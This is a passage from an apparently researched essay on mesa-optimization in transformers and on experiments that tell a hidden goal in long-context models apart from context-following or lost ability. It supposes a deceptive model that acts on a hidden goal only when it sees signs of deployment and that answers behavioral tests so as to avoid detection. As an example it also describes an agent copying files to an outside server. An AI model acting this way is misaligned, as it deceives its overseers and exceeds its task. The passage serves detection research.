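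A model without a hidden goal can still be dangerous. If a model that predicts text well infers that its context comes from a harmful AI system, it will predict what such a system would write next. When the model is running as an agent, the software carries out what it writes.

### Learning procedures inside a transformer

Some evidence suggests that next-token training can create an optimizer inside a model. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict sequences of vectors. In the simplest case, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the model had to estimate it from the context and could not rely on memorization.

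The researchers proposed that the trained model does this by reducing the squared error, over the vectors seen so far, of an estimate Φ that predicts each vector from the one before it.

As in the group's earlier regression experiments, the first layers learned to pair neighboring items, and a single layer of linear attention matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In full transformers with softmax attention and three or seven layers, prediction error fell along the sequence almost exactly as it did for three or seven steps, respectively, of an improved version of gradient descent. The researchers had tuned that procedure for accuracy, not to imitate the transformers, which makes the match more convincing.

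The earlier models had trained directly on regression problems, so critics could attribute the result to that training. The models here trained only to predict the next item, yet they could afterwards solve regression problems placed in their context. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the starts of the training sequences meet a certain condition. The learned procedure recovers the true distribution only under a stronger condition, so an inner optimizer can emerge from training and still be a poor learner.

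All of this concerns synthetic sequences of numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their models as a toy case of mesa-optimization that needs more study outside this controlled setting. *In-Context Language Learning* notes that learning in such simplified problems still differs from in-context learning in models trained on large text corpora.

Even if language models did the same, an internal learning procedure is far from an agent with aims. It fits a matrix Φ to the earlier items and uses it to predict the next one. It doesn't compare possible futures or choose an output for its effect on the world, and Φ disappears with the context. Its objective is a version of the training objective, so the outer loss falls when the inner procedure works better. The result makes it more plausible that training can produce optimizers nobody designed, but this one has no goal that conflicts with prediction.

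Some people dispute whether the word "optimizer" fits. The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, which discusses the earlier work, quotes an objection by the blogger nostalgebraist, who argues that calling a system an optimizer is empty unless it can adapt to a change of objective, because one can invent a function that any given program maximizes. The transformers took gradient steps on one fixed loss. Another comment on the post held that much of the worry about optimizers doesn't apply to a function that ignores real-world consequences. The reply was that the 2019 definition doesn't require an optimizer to consider them. Both points can be right, since a procedure may meet the definition without posing the danger that motivated it.

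Real models may be even messier. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second per move and so relies on rules of thumb shaped by years of search. A goal spread over many such rules would be harder to find than one pursued through a clean search, and harder to tell apart from ordinary habits.

When von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained models regression problems, errors first rose with more examples and then fell. The models had learned to pair every item with the next, so they also paired each answer with the unrelated question after it. Adding a trained separator token between the question-answer pairs improved the results considerably. A shift that appears and then disappears as examples are added can therefore come from a learned procedure that doesn't suit the format, rather than from a motive.

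### Telling the explanations apart

A hidden goal, context-following and a plain loss of ability predict different results. The entries for a hidden goal below assume a goal that the model acts on when the context gets long.

| Observation | Context-following | Hidden goal | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change begins at the same length whatever the content | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
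| The change resembles the examples in the context | Likely | Only by coincidence | Unlikely |
| Unrelated contexts lead to the same unrequested aim | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Harmless tasks still go well | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |

An experiment could separate the effect of length from the effect of examples by comparing three contexts: 200 bad examples in 8,000 tokens, the same 200 spread through 200,000 tokens of neutral text, and 200,000 neutral tokens with no examples. A model that follows its context should change in the first two, though perhaps less in the second, where the examples are harder to use. A model that switches behavior when the context is long should change in the last two. The personality experiments fit context-following, since 128 short exchanges were enough to change the model's behavior. Padding without examples has mostly produced errors and refusal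 rates that moved in either direction, which looks more like lost ability than a switch in behavior.

A more general test is to check whether the context made the behavior more probable. Suppose an agent spends 300,000 tokens reconciling accounts and then starts copying files to an outside server. The experimenter can give the same transcript to a model from another developer, preferably one with no post-training, and compare the probability it assigns to that action at this point with the probability it assigns near the start of the transcript. If the probability has not risen, context-following is a poor explanation. The experimenter should choose the comparison in advance, because it is easy to look back through 300,000 tokens and find something that seems to have prompted the action.

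Developers can also measure the loss separately at each depth in long documents that were not in the training data. This would show the full 0.5-nat increase that was hidden in the overall average. It would detect a goal that worsens predictions of ordinary text, but not a deceptive model that predicts documents well and acts on its goal only when running as an agent.

A deceptive model might change its behavior in response to evidence of deployment rather than the length of the context. Its behavior would then depend on content, so showing such a dependence doesn't by itself rule out a hidden goal. To test for this, an experimenter would have to hold the length and the examples fixed and vary the signs of real use, such as recent dates or live customer records.

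Behavioral tests can also mislead. Hubinger and colleagues list signs of goal-directed behavior, but acknowledge that a deceptive model could give whatever answers avoid detection, and that a harmless predictor can show the same signs if its context leads it to imitate an agent. They suggest comparing the model with people, since behavior far more goal-directed than a person's would be harder to explain as imitation of a person. They put more hope in tools that examine a model's internal workings. For long contexts, a researcher could look for a component that responds to length or to signs of deployment, disable it, and see whether the unwanted behavior stops.
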